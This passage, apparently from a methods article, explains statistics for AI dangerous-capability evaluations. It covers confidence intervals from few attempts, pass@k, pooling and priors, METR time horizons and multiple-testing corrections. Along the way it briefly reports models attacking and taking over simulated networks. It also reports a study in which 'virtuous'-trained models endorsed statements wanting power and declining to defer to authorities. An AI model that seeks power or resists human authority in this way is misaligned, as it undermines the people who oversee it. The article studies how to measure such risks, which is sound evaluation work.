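The Last Ones is a single network, so *M* is 1 and the variance is τ² + ν/*N*. AISI's ten attempts per model reduce the second term but not the first. If τ² were 0.10, the standard error for networks in general would be at least 32 percentage points, even after a million attempts. τ² can't be estimated from one network, so any figure for it has to come from other networks, other systems or expert judgement.

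The precision of a comparison between two models depends on how much the gap between their success rates varies across networks. The gap may vary less than either model's success rate, because a well-defended network is harder for both. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across networks, and unlimited attempts show that Claude Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by exactly 30 points on The Last Ones. A 95% interval for its average lead across all networks would still run from −9 to 69 points.

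Adding a second network does not help much. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, an average of 45%. With two networks, the 95% multiplier from Student's *t*-distribution is 12.7, so the confidence interval is 45% plus or minus 191 percentage points. That range includes every possible average success rate, from 0% to 100%.

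### Tasks that come in groups

Tasks can also be related to each other, for instance if several questions are about the same document or several attacks target the same network. A system that finds one of them easy will probably find the others easy too. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the results within each group before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √(sum over groups of (sum within the group of (score − average score))²)

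Here *n* is the total number of results. If the members of a group tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from the average add up and the standard error grows. Miller compared the two kinds of standard error using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

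The same formula works for repeated attempts, with each task as a group. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at each of five tasks and succeeds 8, 5, 2, 0 and 0 times, or 15 times in 50. Four methods give these 95% intervals for its average success rate on tasks of this kind:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Textbook interval, all 50 attempts pooled | 17% to 43% |
| Clustered standard error | 3% to 57% |
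| Average of five task scores, with *t* multiplier | −13% to 73% |
| Clustered Bayesian model | 11% to 61% |

The clustered interval is much more realistic than the pooled one but still too narrow. The overall average is calculated from the groups themselves, so when there are few groups, their deviations from it are too small. With five equal groups, the formula understates the variance by a fifth on average. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too low, since the *t*-distribution gives 2.78 for five groups. With only one group, as in The Last Ones, the deviations cancel out and the clustered standard error is zero, which would imply perfect certainty.

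*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups, and says that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Better corrections exist, but in simulations with 12 groups, *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) found that even corrected confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should.

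The clustered Bayesian model from Bowyer and colleagues assumes that each group's success rate follows a Beta distribution centred on the overall rate θ. A second number, *d*, controls how similar the groups are, and they differ widely when *d* is small. The prior treats every value of θ as equally likely and gives *d* an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from the prior and weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed scores. It then resamples the values of θ by weight and takes the middle 95%.

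In the team's simulations with grouped data, this was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. Coverage was too low for the textbook and clustered intervals in small samples. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore the groups, also had the wrong coverage.

As in the team's simpler simulations, the simulated data followed the Bayesian model's assumptions. The model still did well when θ didn't match its prior, but those checks seem to have left the distribution of *d* unchanged, so they don't show what happens when tasks vary much more or much less than the prior implies. This matters most with very few groups, because with one network the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior for *d*.

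### At least one success, or all successes

An average success rate doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that developers can fix or avoid failures on known tasks, but not unpredictable ones. Two measures capture the difference. For a task with success rate *p*:

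- pass@*k* is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, *p*^*k*

On a single task, the system with the higher *p* leads on both measures. Across several tasks, the order can change. Suppose system A always succeeds on four tasks out of ten and never on the other six, while system B has a 30% chance on all ten:

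| System | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |

B is more dangerous when an attacker can retry unnoticed, because one success is enough. If the first failure alerts the defenders, pass@1 is the more relevant measure and A is more dangerous. pass^*k* suits cases where a single failure does serious harm, such as a safeguard that must block the same request every time.

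Real systems fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% success rate, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 0.5%. Applying the formulas to an average success rate can therefore give badly wrong results, so evaluators should calculate both measures for each task before averaging.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k from few attempts

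The standard estimates for a system with *c* successes in *N* attempts are based on every possible draw of *k* of those attempts. The estimate of pass^*k* is the share of draws that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@*k* is the share that contain at least one. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Of the 252 ways to draw five of those attempts, six contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 2.4%.

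A common shortcut is to estimate pass^*k* by raising the observed success rate to the *k*th power, which here gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this overestimates pass^*k* on average. If the true success rate is 60%, pass^5 is 7.8%, but the shortcut's estimates from ten attempts average 13.3%.

The standard estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Milletarì and Kundu derive its exact variance by considering two random draws of *k* attempts that share *r* of them. If *w*ᵣ is the probability of sharing exactly *r*, then:

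variance of the pass^*k* estimate = sum over *r* from 1 to *k* of *w*ᵣ × (*p*^(2*k* − *r*) − *p*^(2*k*))

Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* in the variance formula for pass^*k* gives the variance for pass@*k*. At a true success rate of 60%, pass^5 is 7.8%, but an estimate from ten attempts has a standard error of 13 points. At a true rate of 30%, pass@5 is 83%, and the standard error with ten attempts is 21 points. About 15% of these ten-attempt tests would give a pass@5 estimate of 50% or lower.

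Putting the observed rate into these formulas gives a standard error of zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the same fault as in the textbook interval. For a single task, converting the limits of a Wilson interval is safer. GPT-5.5's interval of 10.8% to 60.3% on The Last Ones converts to a pass@5 of 44% to 99%, and Mythos Preview's interval of 31.3% to 83.2% converts to a pass^5 of 0.3% to 40%.

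*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that 2*k* to 4*k* attempts per problem are enough for a stable estimate of pass@*k*. That may be true of an average over many problems, where the errors partly cancel out, but it is too optimistic for a single network. The 21-point standard error above comes from ten attempts with *k* = 5, which is within the recommended range.

With hundreds of tasks, the two measures can show what kind of improvement a model has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks from the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), with 20 attempts at each. The trained model's average success rate was 4 to 15 points higher in all five business areas, and its estimated pass^*k* was also higher. But its lead was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at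 pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. In a dangerous-capability test, the same pattern would mean that the new model greatly helped an attacker who had only one attempt but added little for one who could try many times.

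## Can results from other tasks and systems make up for missing data?

An evaluator with ten attempts at one network usually has other results, such as the same system's scores on shorter cyber tasks or older systems' scores on the same network. Statistical models can use these results to improve an estimate based on few attempts. When the tasks or systems are alike, this can cut the typical error by more than half. But the older or related results can outweigh the new ones, which is most harmful when a system has just gained an ability that earlier systems lacked.

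### Partial pooling

Suppose a system has attempted several kinds of cyber task, some only a few times. The evaluator could estimate the success rate for each kind from that kind's results alone, or use the average across all kinds. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes the same choice for topics within a question set. A topic's own average is noisy if the topic has few questions, and an estimate based on other topics may be biased.

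Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

pooled estimate = *w* × (the group's own success rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the average of similar groups)

*w* = *n*/(*n* + *m*), where *m* = ν/τ²

Here *n* is the number of attempts in the group. As before, τ² is the variance of the true success rates, now between groups, and ν is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The average of the other groups counts as much as *m* extra attempts. If the groups are nearly identical, τ² is small and *m* is large, so each group's estimate depends heavily on the results from the others.

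Take a system whose success rates on different kinds of task average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then τ² is 0.01, ν is 0.21 − 0.01, or 0.20, and *m* is 20. Two kinds of task with the same observed success rate get very different estimates:

| Kind of task | Result | Weight on own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 4 of 5 (80%) | 20% | 40% |
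| Password cracking | 160 of 200 (80%) | 91% | 75% |

The estimate for network attacks moves most of the way to the average, while the one for password cracking hardly moves. In Bayesian terms, both estimates use a Beta(6, 14) prior. The 95% credible interval for network attacks is 22% to 59%, compared with a Wilson interval of 38% to 96% from the five attempts alone.

In this example, pooling reduces the typical error of an estimate from 20 points to 9 with five attempts, but only from 3.2 points to 3.0 with 200. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) similarly proved that when two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) are compared across many data sets, pooled estimates of the difference have a lower average squared error than separate ones. Both results are averages over all groups, so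 pooling can still make the estimate for an unusual group worse.

Analysts can estimate both the average and the spread from the data when there are dozens of groups. Two or three groups provide little information about the spread, so the amount of pooling then depends mostly on the analyst's prior.

A single Beta distribution may also fit badly if a system always solves some tasks and never solves others. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of Beta distributions instead. Its estimates from five attempts per task closely tracked those from 80.

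### A model with terms for system, task and domain

A multilevel logistic model applies partial pooling to several kinds of group at once. It works with the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so adding terms together never produces a success rate below 0% or above 100%. For system *i* attempting task *j* in domain *k*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = μ + system*ᵢ* + domain*ₖ* + task*ⱼ* + (system × domain)*ᵢₖ*

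The overall level is μ, and the other terms raise or lower it. If μ is −1, an average system has a 27% chance on an average task. A system term of +1 raises this to 50%, and a task term of −2 then lowers it to 12%. The model assumes that the terms of each type come from a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation of each distribution is estimated from the data, and a small one means strong pooling.

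The task term makes comparisons between systems that attempted different tasks fairer, because it adjusts for one system having had a harder set. This works only if shared tasks or other systems link the two sets of results.

The last term lets a system be unusually good or bad in one domain. Without it, a system that is better at answering biology questions must be better at attacking networks by the same amount on the log-odds scale. An evaluator looking for a new dangerous skill should therefore include this term, even though it is the hardest to estimate.

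### HiBayES

AISI developed HiBayES, a framework and software package for evaluations with few data points, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (*HiBayES*, 2025) claim that it gives reliable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The software fits multilevel models by drawing thousands of samples from the joint distribution of all the terms, and uses the samples to calculate an estimate and a credible interval for every system, domain and task.

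In its first example, the team tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated the model's success rate at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, while HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains. The team contrasts HiBayES with a paired t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, which would require discarding or padding data to make the two sets the same size. This is a weak comparison because the domains contain different questions, so the natural choice is an unpaired test, which works with sets of unequal size.

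In the second example, HiBayES and t-tests both found that GPT-4o did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a coding benchmark and a reading benchmark. The team reports that HiBayES was less overconfident because it gave wider ranges than the conventional standard errors, but this compares 95% intervals with bars of one standard error, which are always narrower. On the coding benchmark's 1,000 questions, the HiBayES interval for GPT-4o runs from 47% to 53%, which is what the textbook 95% formula gives for a score of 50%.

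The third example is closer to a dangerous-capability test. The team ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits these results poorly, so the team compared it with a beta-binomial model, which gives each set of results its own success probability drawn from a Beta distribution.

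HiBayES chooses between statistical models using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data. WAIC is based on the probability the model gives to the observed results, with a penalty for its effective number of parameters. The beta-binomial model scored best. One of the models it beat was a binomial model that left out reasoning effort, meaning how much computation a system spends before answering. Because the two models differed in both respects, their scores can't isolate the effect of reasoning effort. The separate estimates are clearer evidence, and they suggest that more reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

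None of these examples has fewer than 20 data points in total. GAIA has ten attempts per task but 11,650 results altogether. The team cites statistics textbooks for the claim about very small datasets.

The choice of prior matters much more with ten attempts than with thousands of questions, where the data easily outweigh it. In the second example, the prior gives the systems' terms a standard deviation of around 0.1 in log odds. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview's 60% and GPT-5.5's 30% differ by 1.25 in log odds, and with ten attempts each, the sampling variance of that difference is about 0.89. The prior variance of the difference is only 0.02 (0.1² for each system). The data would therefore get a weight of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.89), or about 2%, and Mythos Preview's lead would shrink from 30 percentage points to less than one.

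Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which would catch this problem. Before fitting the model, the analyst generates artificial results from the prior and judges whether they look reasonable. This prior would almost never produce a 30-point gap between true success rates, so it is plainly wrong for comparing systems on a cyber range.

Their equivalence rule also works badly with few attempts. It declares two systems equivalent whenever one system's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. If one system succeeds in 500 of 1,000 attempts, its interval runs from 47% to 53%, which lies inside GPT-5.5's interval of 11% to 61%. The rule would call them equivalent, although GPT-5.5's true rate could be 15%. Corani and colleagues use a better rule. They choose a range of differences too small to matter, such as one percentage point either way, and declare equivalence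 only if the difference very probably lies in that range. Ten attempts would almost never be enough to meet that standard.

### NIST's mixed models

NIST tested a related method on much more data. Keller and colleagues wanted to estimate generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider class of questions. They used generalized linear mixed models, which are multilevel models of the kind described above, to analyse 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

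The mixed models gave about the same estimates as simple averages. According to NIST, the interval from the simple average was the widest, one that used repeated answers to each question was narrower, and the mixed model's was the narrowest. The mixed model narrows the interval by analysing all 22 systems together, so that every system's answers help to show how difficult each question is.

The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, and NIST claims the advantage only for well-specified models. Mixed models usually assume that question difficulties follow a normal distribution. The simplest ones also assume that, after accounting for overall ability, a question is equally hard for every system. A system with an unusual mix of strengths violates this second assumption. The fitted models allow some checks, and their difficulty estimates can reveal faulty questions.

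These benchmarks have far more questions than AISI has cyber ranges. Arawjo points out that Keller and colleagues themselves say any frequentist method (one that uses no prior, such as a confidence interval) is of limited use on very small benchmarks.

### METR's time horizon

Very long tasks are expensive to build, so METR uses results on shorter ones to help estimate how a system would perform on them. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a system should succeed half the time. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the fitted curve, which can be written as:

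*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the system's results most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to the fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

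The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of about that length and always failed on another third.

METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30, so the top of the interval is well beyond the longest task and depends on the curve having the right shape. METR describes measurements in this range as unstable and doesn't give precise estimates above 16 hours.

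METR calculates each system's interval with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts. The interval therefore includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which a bootstrap of attempts alone would leave out. But METR resamples separately for each system, so the intervals are a poor guide to comparisons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range contains all of Mythos Preview's interval. Resampling the same tasks for both systems and calculating the ratio of their horizons each time would give a fairer, paired comparison.

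Adding long tasks narrows the interval. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Only five of the 31 tasks have measured human times, and the rest have estimated times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November 2026.

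### How much the horizon depends on the curve

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The original calculation included a penalty on the square of each system's slope, β, which made the curves too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The mistake was to pull the slopes towards zero, a value that would mean task length makes no difference to success. When METR pulled them towards their average across systems instead, predictions for task families left out of the fit improved, and they were best when all systems shared the same slope. This is good evidence for using other systems' results to estimate a system's slope, because its own results are too noisy.

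Another of METR's checks shows how strongly easy tasks can affect the estimate for hard ones. METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's performance was strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve flatter, which raised its predictions for very long tasks.

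Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. Dropping the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done well on five research tasks among them. All of these estimates fall within the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

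The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. NIST found a similar mismatch on GPQA-Diamond, where question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

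The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that correcting for random errors in them could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same analysis, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend across many systems is more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

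Forecasts made without testing the new system on METR's tasks can differ even more. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, using the relationship between earlier models' benchmark scores and their horizons. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6 and got 87 hours, which is outside METR's interval. Donahue's relationship fitted 14 earlier reasoning models almost perfectly, but a new model may not follow the same pattern.

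### A few expert labels and many machine labels

Sometimes the attempts are plentiful but the expert judgements are scarce. A biologist may need an hour to decide whether a novice's plan would work, while a language model can grade hundreds of plans in minutes. Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label. It uses the machine's labels for most items and corrects them with a random sample that experts have also labelled:

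estimate = (average machine label on the other items) + (average of expert label − machine label on the shared items)

Suppose a machine grades 500 plans and marks 30% as successful. Experts and the machine both grade another 25. The machine marks eight of these as successful, but the experts accept only five of those eight. The correction is therefore −3/25, or −12 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 18%.

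The variance of this estimate is the variance of the machine's labels divided by 500, plus the variance of the expert–machine differences divided by 25. Its standard error is 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 for the 25 expert labels alone, so the 500 machine labels help about as much as nine or ten more expert labels would. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the machine's labels by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the standard error to 5.6 points, as much as doubling the number of expert labels would.

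The gain depends mainly on ρ², the squared correlation between expert and machine labels. With unlimited machine labels and the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction ρ². Arawjo suggests the method is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and that a machine grader with a ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use. He also warns against running significance tests on uncorrected machine labels, even when the machine agrees closely with experts. In one of his demonstrations, a grader with "substantial agreement" produced a false finding that looked highly significant.

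The correction becomes unreliable when there are very few expert labels. Arawjo applies his 15-item minimum to expert labels too. He bases it loosely on his simulations, where false alarms were hardest to control at that size. He also cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the method performs poorly with very few labels. The best weight is also hard to estimate from a small sample, so his software pulls it towards a more stable value.

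The basic formula also shares the textbook interval's fault. If experts and the machine agree on all 25 shared items, the estimated variance of the correction is zero, as if the machine never made mistakes. A Wilson interval for the machine's error rate would still extend to 13%.

Rare successes make the problem worse. If only 1% of plans would work, a random sample of 25 has a 78% chance of containing none of them, and a sample with none can't show how often the machine misses a real success. The method also can't replace missing attempts. AISI can tell automatically whether a model has taken over The Last Ones, so grading doesn't limit that test.

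### When the new system is unlike the old ones

Pooling assumes that the new system resembles the systems whose results are pooled with its own, but evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities are often looking for a system that differs from earlier ones. Suppose earlier models' success rates on a cyber range averaged 5%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. This corresponds to a Beta(1, 19) prior, which carries as much weight as 20 attempts. A new model then succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, and the evaluator wants to know whether its true success rate is above 25%.

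| Prior | Estimated success rate | Probability that the rate is above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, nothing borrowed | 50% | 97% |
| Earlier models, worth 5 attempts | 35% | 79% |
| Earlier models, worth 20 attempts | 20% | 23% |
| Mixture: 90% earlier models (20 attempts), 10% uniform | 46% | 86% |

If the evaluator gave the earlier models' results full weight, they would conclude that the new model is probably below the threshold, even though it succeeded in half its attempts. With the same prior, the estimated success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would be only 41%, despite 12 successes in 12 attempts.

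Luettgau and colleagues defend informative priors by arguing that evaluators usually know something about a new system from its predecessors, so it is often unreasonable to treat every success rate as equally likely. This argument is good when the new model is a small update but much weaker after a major change in training or scale, and evaluators may not know in advance which kind of release they are testing.

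A different method of borrowing has a related weakness. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) ranked new models among six older ones that had each answered the same 50 questions ten times. The rankings were stable with as few as 20 questions, but with ten or fewer, no position had a probability above 50%. The method puts all models on a single scale of ability, so a model with one new dangerous skill would only move up the scale, and its rank would not show that it had the skill.

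Robust priors reduce the danger by allowing for the possibility that the earlier models are no guide to the new one. The mixture in the table gives this a 10% chance, represented by its uniform part. Five successes in ten attempts would be very surprising if the new model resembled the earlier ones, so the weight on the uniform part rises to 86% and the earlier data lose most of their influence. After ten failures, that weight falls to 1.5% and the evaluator keeps almost all the benefit of the earlier data. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, the mixture gives an estimate of 93%.

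Corani and colleagues get a similar effect by replacing the normal distribution of group differences with Student's *t*-distribution, which gives extreme values more probability and so pulls them less towards the average. Neither approach helps much with a small departure. After 2 successes in 10 attempts, the mixture gives the uniform part only 11% of the weight and estimates a success rate of 12%, so evaluators could still miss a capability that is only starting to appear.

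A prior-sensitivity check repeats the analysis with several reasonable priors, as in the table. Corani and colleagues found that making one of their priors ten times narrower did not change the results, but that the results were somewhat sensitive to another prior, which controlled how common extreme values were. They therefore had the model average over a range of settings. In a safety test, it is better to show the result for each prior, because an average would hide that the conclusion depends on the prior.

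The simplest protection is to report the unpooled result next to the pooled one, with the raw counts. If the two lead to different decisions, the evaluator should run more attempts at the task. If the new model in the table kept succeeding half the time and reached 20 successes in 40 attempts, then even with the strongest prior, there would be a 95% probability that its success rate is above 25%.

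## Can a difference within a subgroup be trusted?

A new model may score about the same as its predecessor on a whole test and still be much better at one kind of task. Evaluators look for such differences by splitting the results into subgroups, such as domains of the test (biology questions or network attacks, for example), languages, groups of users, types of attack or deployment settings. Each subgroup has fewer results than the whole test, so its estimates are less certain, and every extra subgroup is another chance for a false alarm.

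### Significant in one subgroup but not in another

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on different sets of written principles. One set describes a virtuous agent with projects of its own, and another describes a subordinate agent that defers to human authority. The team then measured how often each model gave harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. These are two of the categories for models built on Mistral-7B:

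| Category | Virtuous model | Subordinate model | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 1 of 52 | 10 of 52 | 17 points | 1.1% |
| Illegal activities | 0 of 53 | 5 of 53 | 9 points | 5.7% |

The p-value for the subordinate model's gap is below 5% on cybercrime and 5.7% on illegal activities. This doesn't show that the gap on illegal activities is zero, or that it is smaller than the gap on cybercrime. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, people very often make the mistake of inferring such a difference when p-values fall on either side of 5%.

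The right question is whether the two gaps differ from each other. Statisticians call the difference between them an interaction, and its standard error combines the standard errors of the two gaps:

interaction = (gap in subgroup 1) − (gap in subgroup 2)

standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here the interaction is 7.9 points. The gaps have standard errors of 5.8 and 4.0 points, which combine to 7.0. The interaction is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 26%. This calculation uses the textbook formula, which gives the 0 of 53 result a standard error of zero. It is safer to calculate a Newcombe interval for each gap and combine the two in the same way, which gives a range of −8 to 23 points for the interaction. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gaps differ.

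The answer can also depend on how the evaluator measures the gap. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 10% to 20% on easy networks and from 1% to 2% on hard ones. Measured in percentage points, the interaction is large, because the gap is 10 points on easy networks and 1 point on hard ones. Measured as a ratio, there is no interaction, because the success rate doubles on both. The two measures often disagree like this when a capability is rare, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

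### How much data an interaction needs

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains why interactions are hard to detect. Suppose two systems make *N* attempts in total, split equally between the systems and between two subgroups, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single result.

1. The average gap compares two averages of *N*/2 results each. Its variance is 2 × σ²/(*N*/2), so its standard error is 2σ/√*N*.
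2. The interaction combines four averages of *N*/4 results each. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(*N*/4), so its standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice as large.

When test cases are split evenly between two subgroups, the difference between the subgroups' gaps (the interaction) has about twice the standard error of the average gap. Halving a standard error takes four times as much data, so detecting an interaction as large as the average gap takes four times the sample for the same power. Detecting one half that size takes 16 times the sample.

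| Gaps in the two subgroups | Average gap | Interaction | Sample needed, compared with the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 points | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 30 and 10 points | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 25 and 15 points | 20 | 10 | 16 times |

Detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 30% takes about 42 attempts per system. If that 30-point gap is an average of 45 points on one kind of network and 15 on another, showing that the two gaps differ takes roughly 168 attempts per system. If the gaps are 37.5 and 22.5 points, it takes roughly 670.

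The last row of the table is Gelman's default because he expects most effects to be fairly stable across groups. He accepts that other cases need less data. An evaluator looking for a new dangerous skill may well expect the pattern in the first row, where one model is far ahead in one domain and the two are level in the other. In that case, the factor of 16 would overstate the data needed.

Most tests are designed to detect an overall difference and have little power to detect interactions. In his original 2018 post, Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for the average gap has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. Statistically significant estimates of that interaction would on average be more than three times its true size.

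Unequal subgroups increase the number of attempts needed to test an interaction. If only 10% of the attempts are in one subgroup, the test needs about 2.8 times as many as it would with an equal split. Testing whether a change in conditions weakens an earlier effect also takes a larger sample. In an example from Data Colada, a 100-person study found an effect, and researchers want to show that a change in conditions reduces it by 70%. They would need 800 people to match the original study's power.

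### Thirteen categories and 39 tests

Del Pinal and colleagues also asked their models whether they would endorse 779 statements, such as a wish for as much power as possible. The statements fall into 13 categories of 59 or 60. The team compared three models built on Qwen3.5: the virtuous one, the subordinate one, and a "minimal" one trained on a single line such as "Be virtuous." Comparing each pair in each category took 39 tests, and the team notes that it did not correct the p-values for multiple testing.

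If the three models were equally likely to give risky answers, about two of the 39 tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. If the tests were also independent, there would be an 86% chance of at least one false positive. The study found 19 significant results, so most of them probably reflect real differences, but the p-values alone don't show which ones.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on which category differences are real. Across all the statements, the virtuous model gave risky answers to 49.7% and the subordinate model to 29.1%, with a p-value far below one in a billion. The virtuous and minimal models are harder to compare. The minimal model's overall rate was 47.4%, which is not significantly different from the virtuous model's, but three of the 13 categories had p-values below 5%. The virtuous model gave more risky answers in two of them and fewer in the third.

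A single interaction test can check all 13 categories. It measures how many standard errors each category's gap is from the average gap, then squares these distances and adds them up. Applied to the published percentages, it gives a p-value of about 1%, so the difference between these two models probably varies by category, although their overall scores are nearly equal. The test doesn't identify which categories are responsible.

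### Three ways to handle many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 39 tests, a result must have a p-value below 5%/39, or 0.13%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests at or below 5%. Nine of the 19 results remain significant.

False-discovery-rate control accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the significant results. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, works like this:

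1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/39, the next with 2 × 5%/39, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is below its limit, and count it and every smaller one as significant.

In this study, the 15th smallest p-value is 1.8%, just below its limit of 1.9%. The 16th is 2.7%, above its limit of 2.1%, and all later p-values also exceed their limits, so 15 results remain. The method's guarantee assumes the tests are independent or positively related. These tests share models, so the 5% limit is approximate.

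Multilevel models use partial pooling to pull the gap between systems in each subgroup towards the average gap. The evaluator then looks at the size of each gap and its interval instead of counting significant results.

The three methods give different results for the largest gap between the virtuous and minimal models. The virtuous model gave risky answers to 43% of the statements about deferring to authorities, and the minimal model to 18% (p = 0.003). This gap is significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction but not after the Bonferroni correction. A rough multilevel calculation shrinks it from 25 points to about 15.

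Whether a result survives correction also depends on which tests the evaluator counts together. If this pair of models had been the whole study, the Bonferroni threshold for its 13 tests would have been 0.38%, and the same result would have passed. An evaluator can therefore get a more convenient answer by choosing which tests to count together after seeing the p-values.

### Can strict correction hide real dangers?

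Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a difference within a subgroup can be trusted. In the experiments they discuss, which test how much AI helps people do harm, missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, and publishing both the raw and corrected p-values with effect sizes and confidence intervals.

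A stricter significance threshold makes real differences easier to miss. Suppose one model does something dangerous in 30% of the cases in a category and another does it in 10%, with 60 cases for each model. A test at the usual 5% threshold detects the difference about 79% of the time, but at the Bonferroni threshold for 39 tests, it does so only about 31% of the time. Adding harmless categories to the evaluation would lower that rate further, so a more thorough evaluation could become less likely to detect the difference in the dangerous category.

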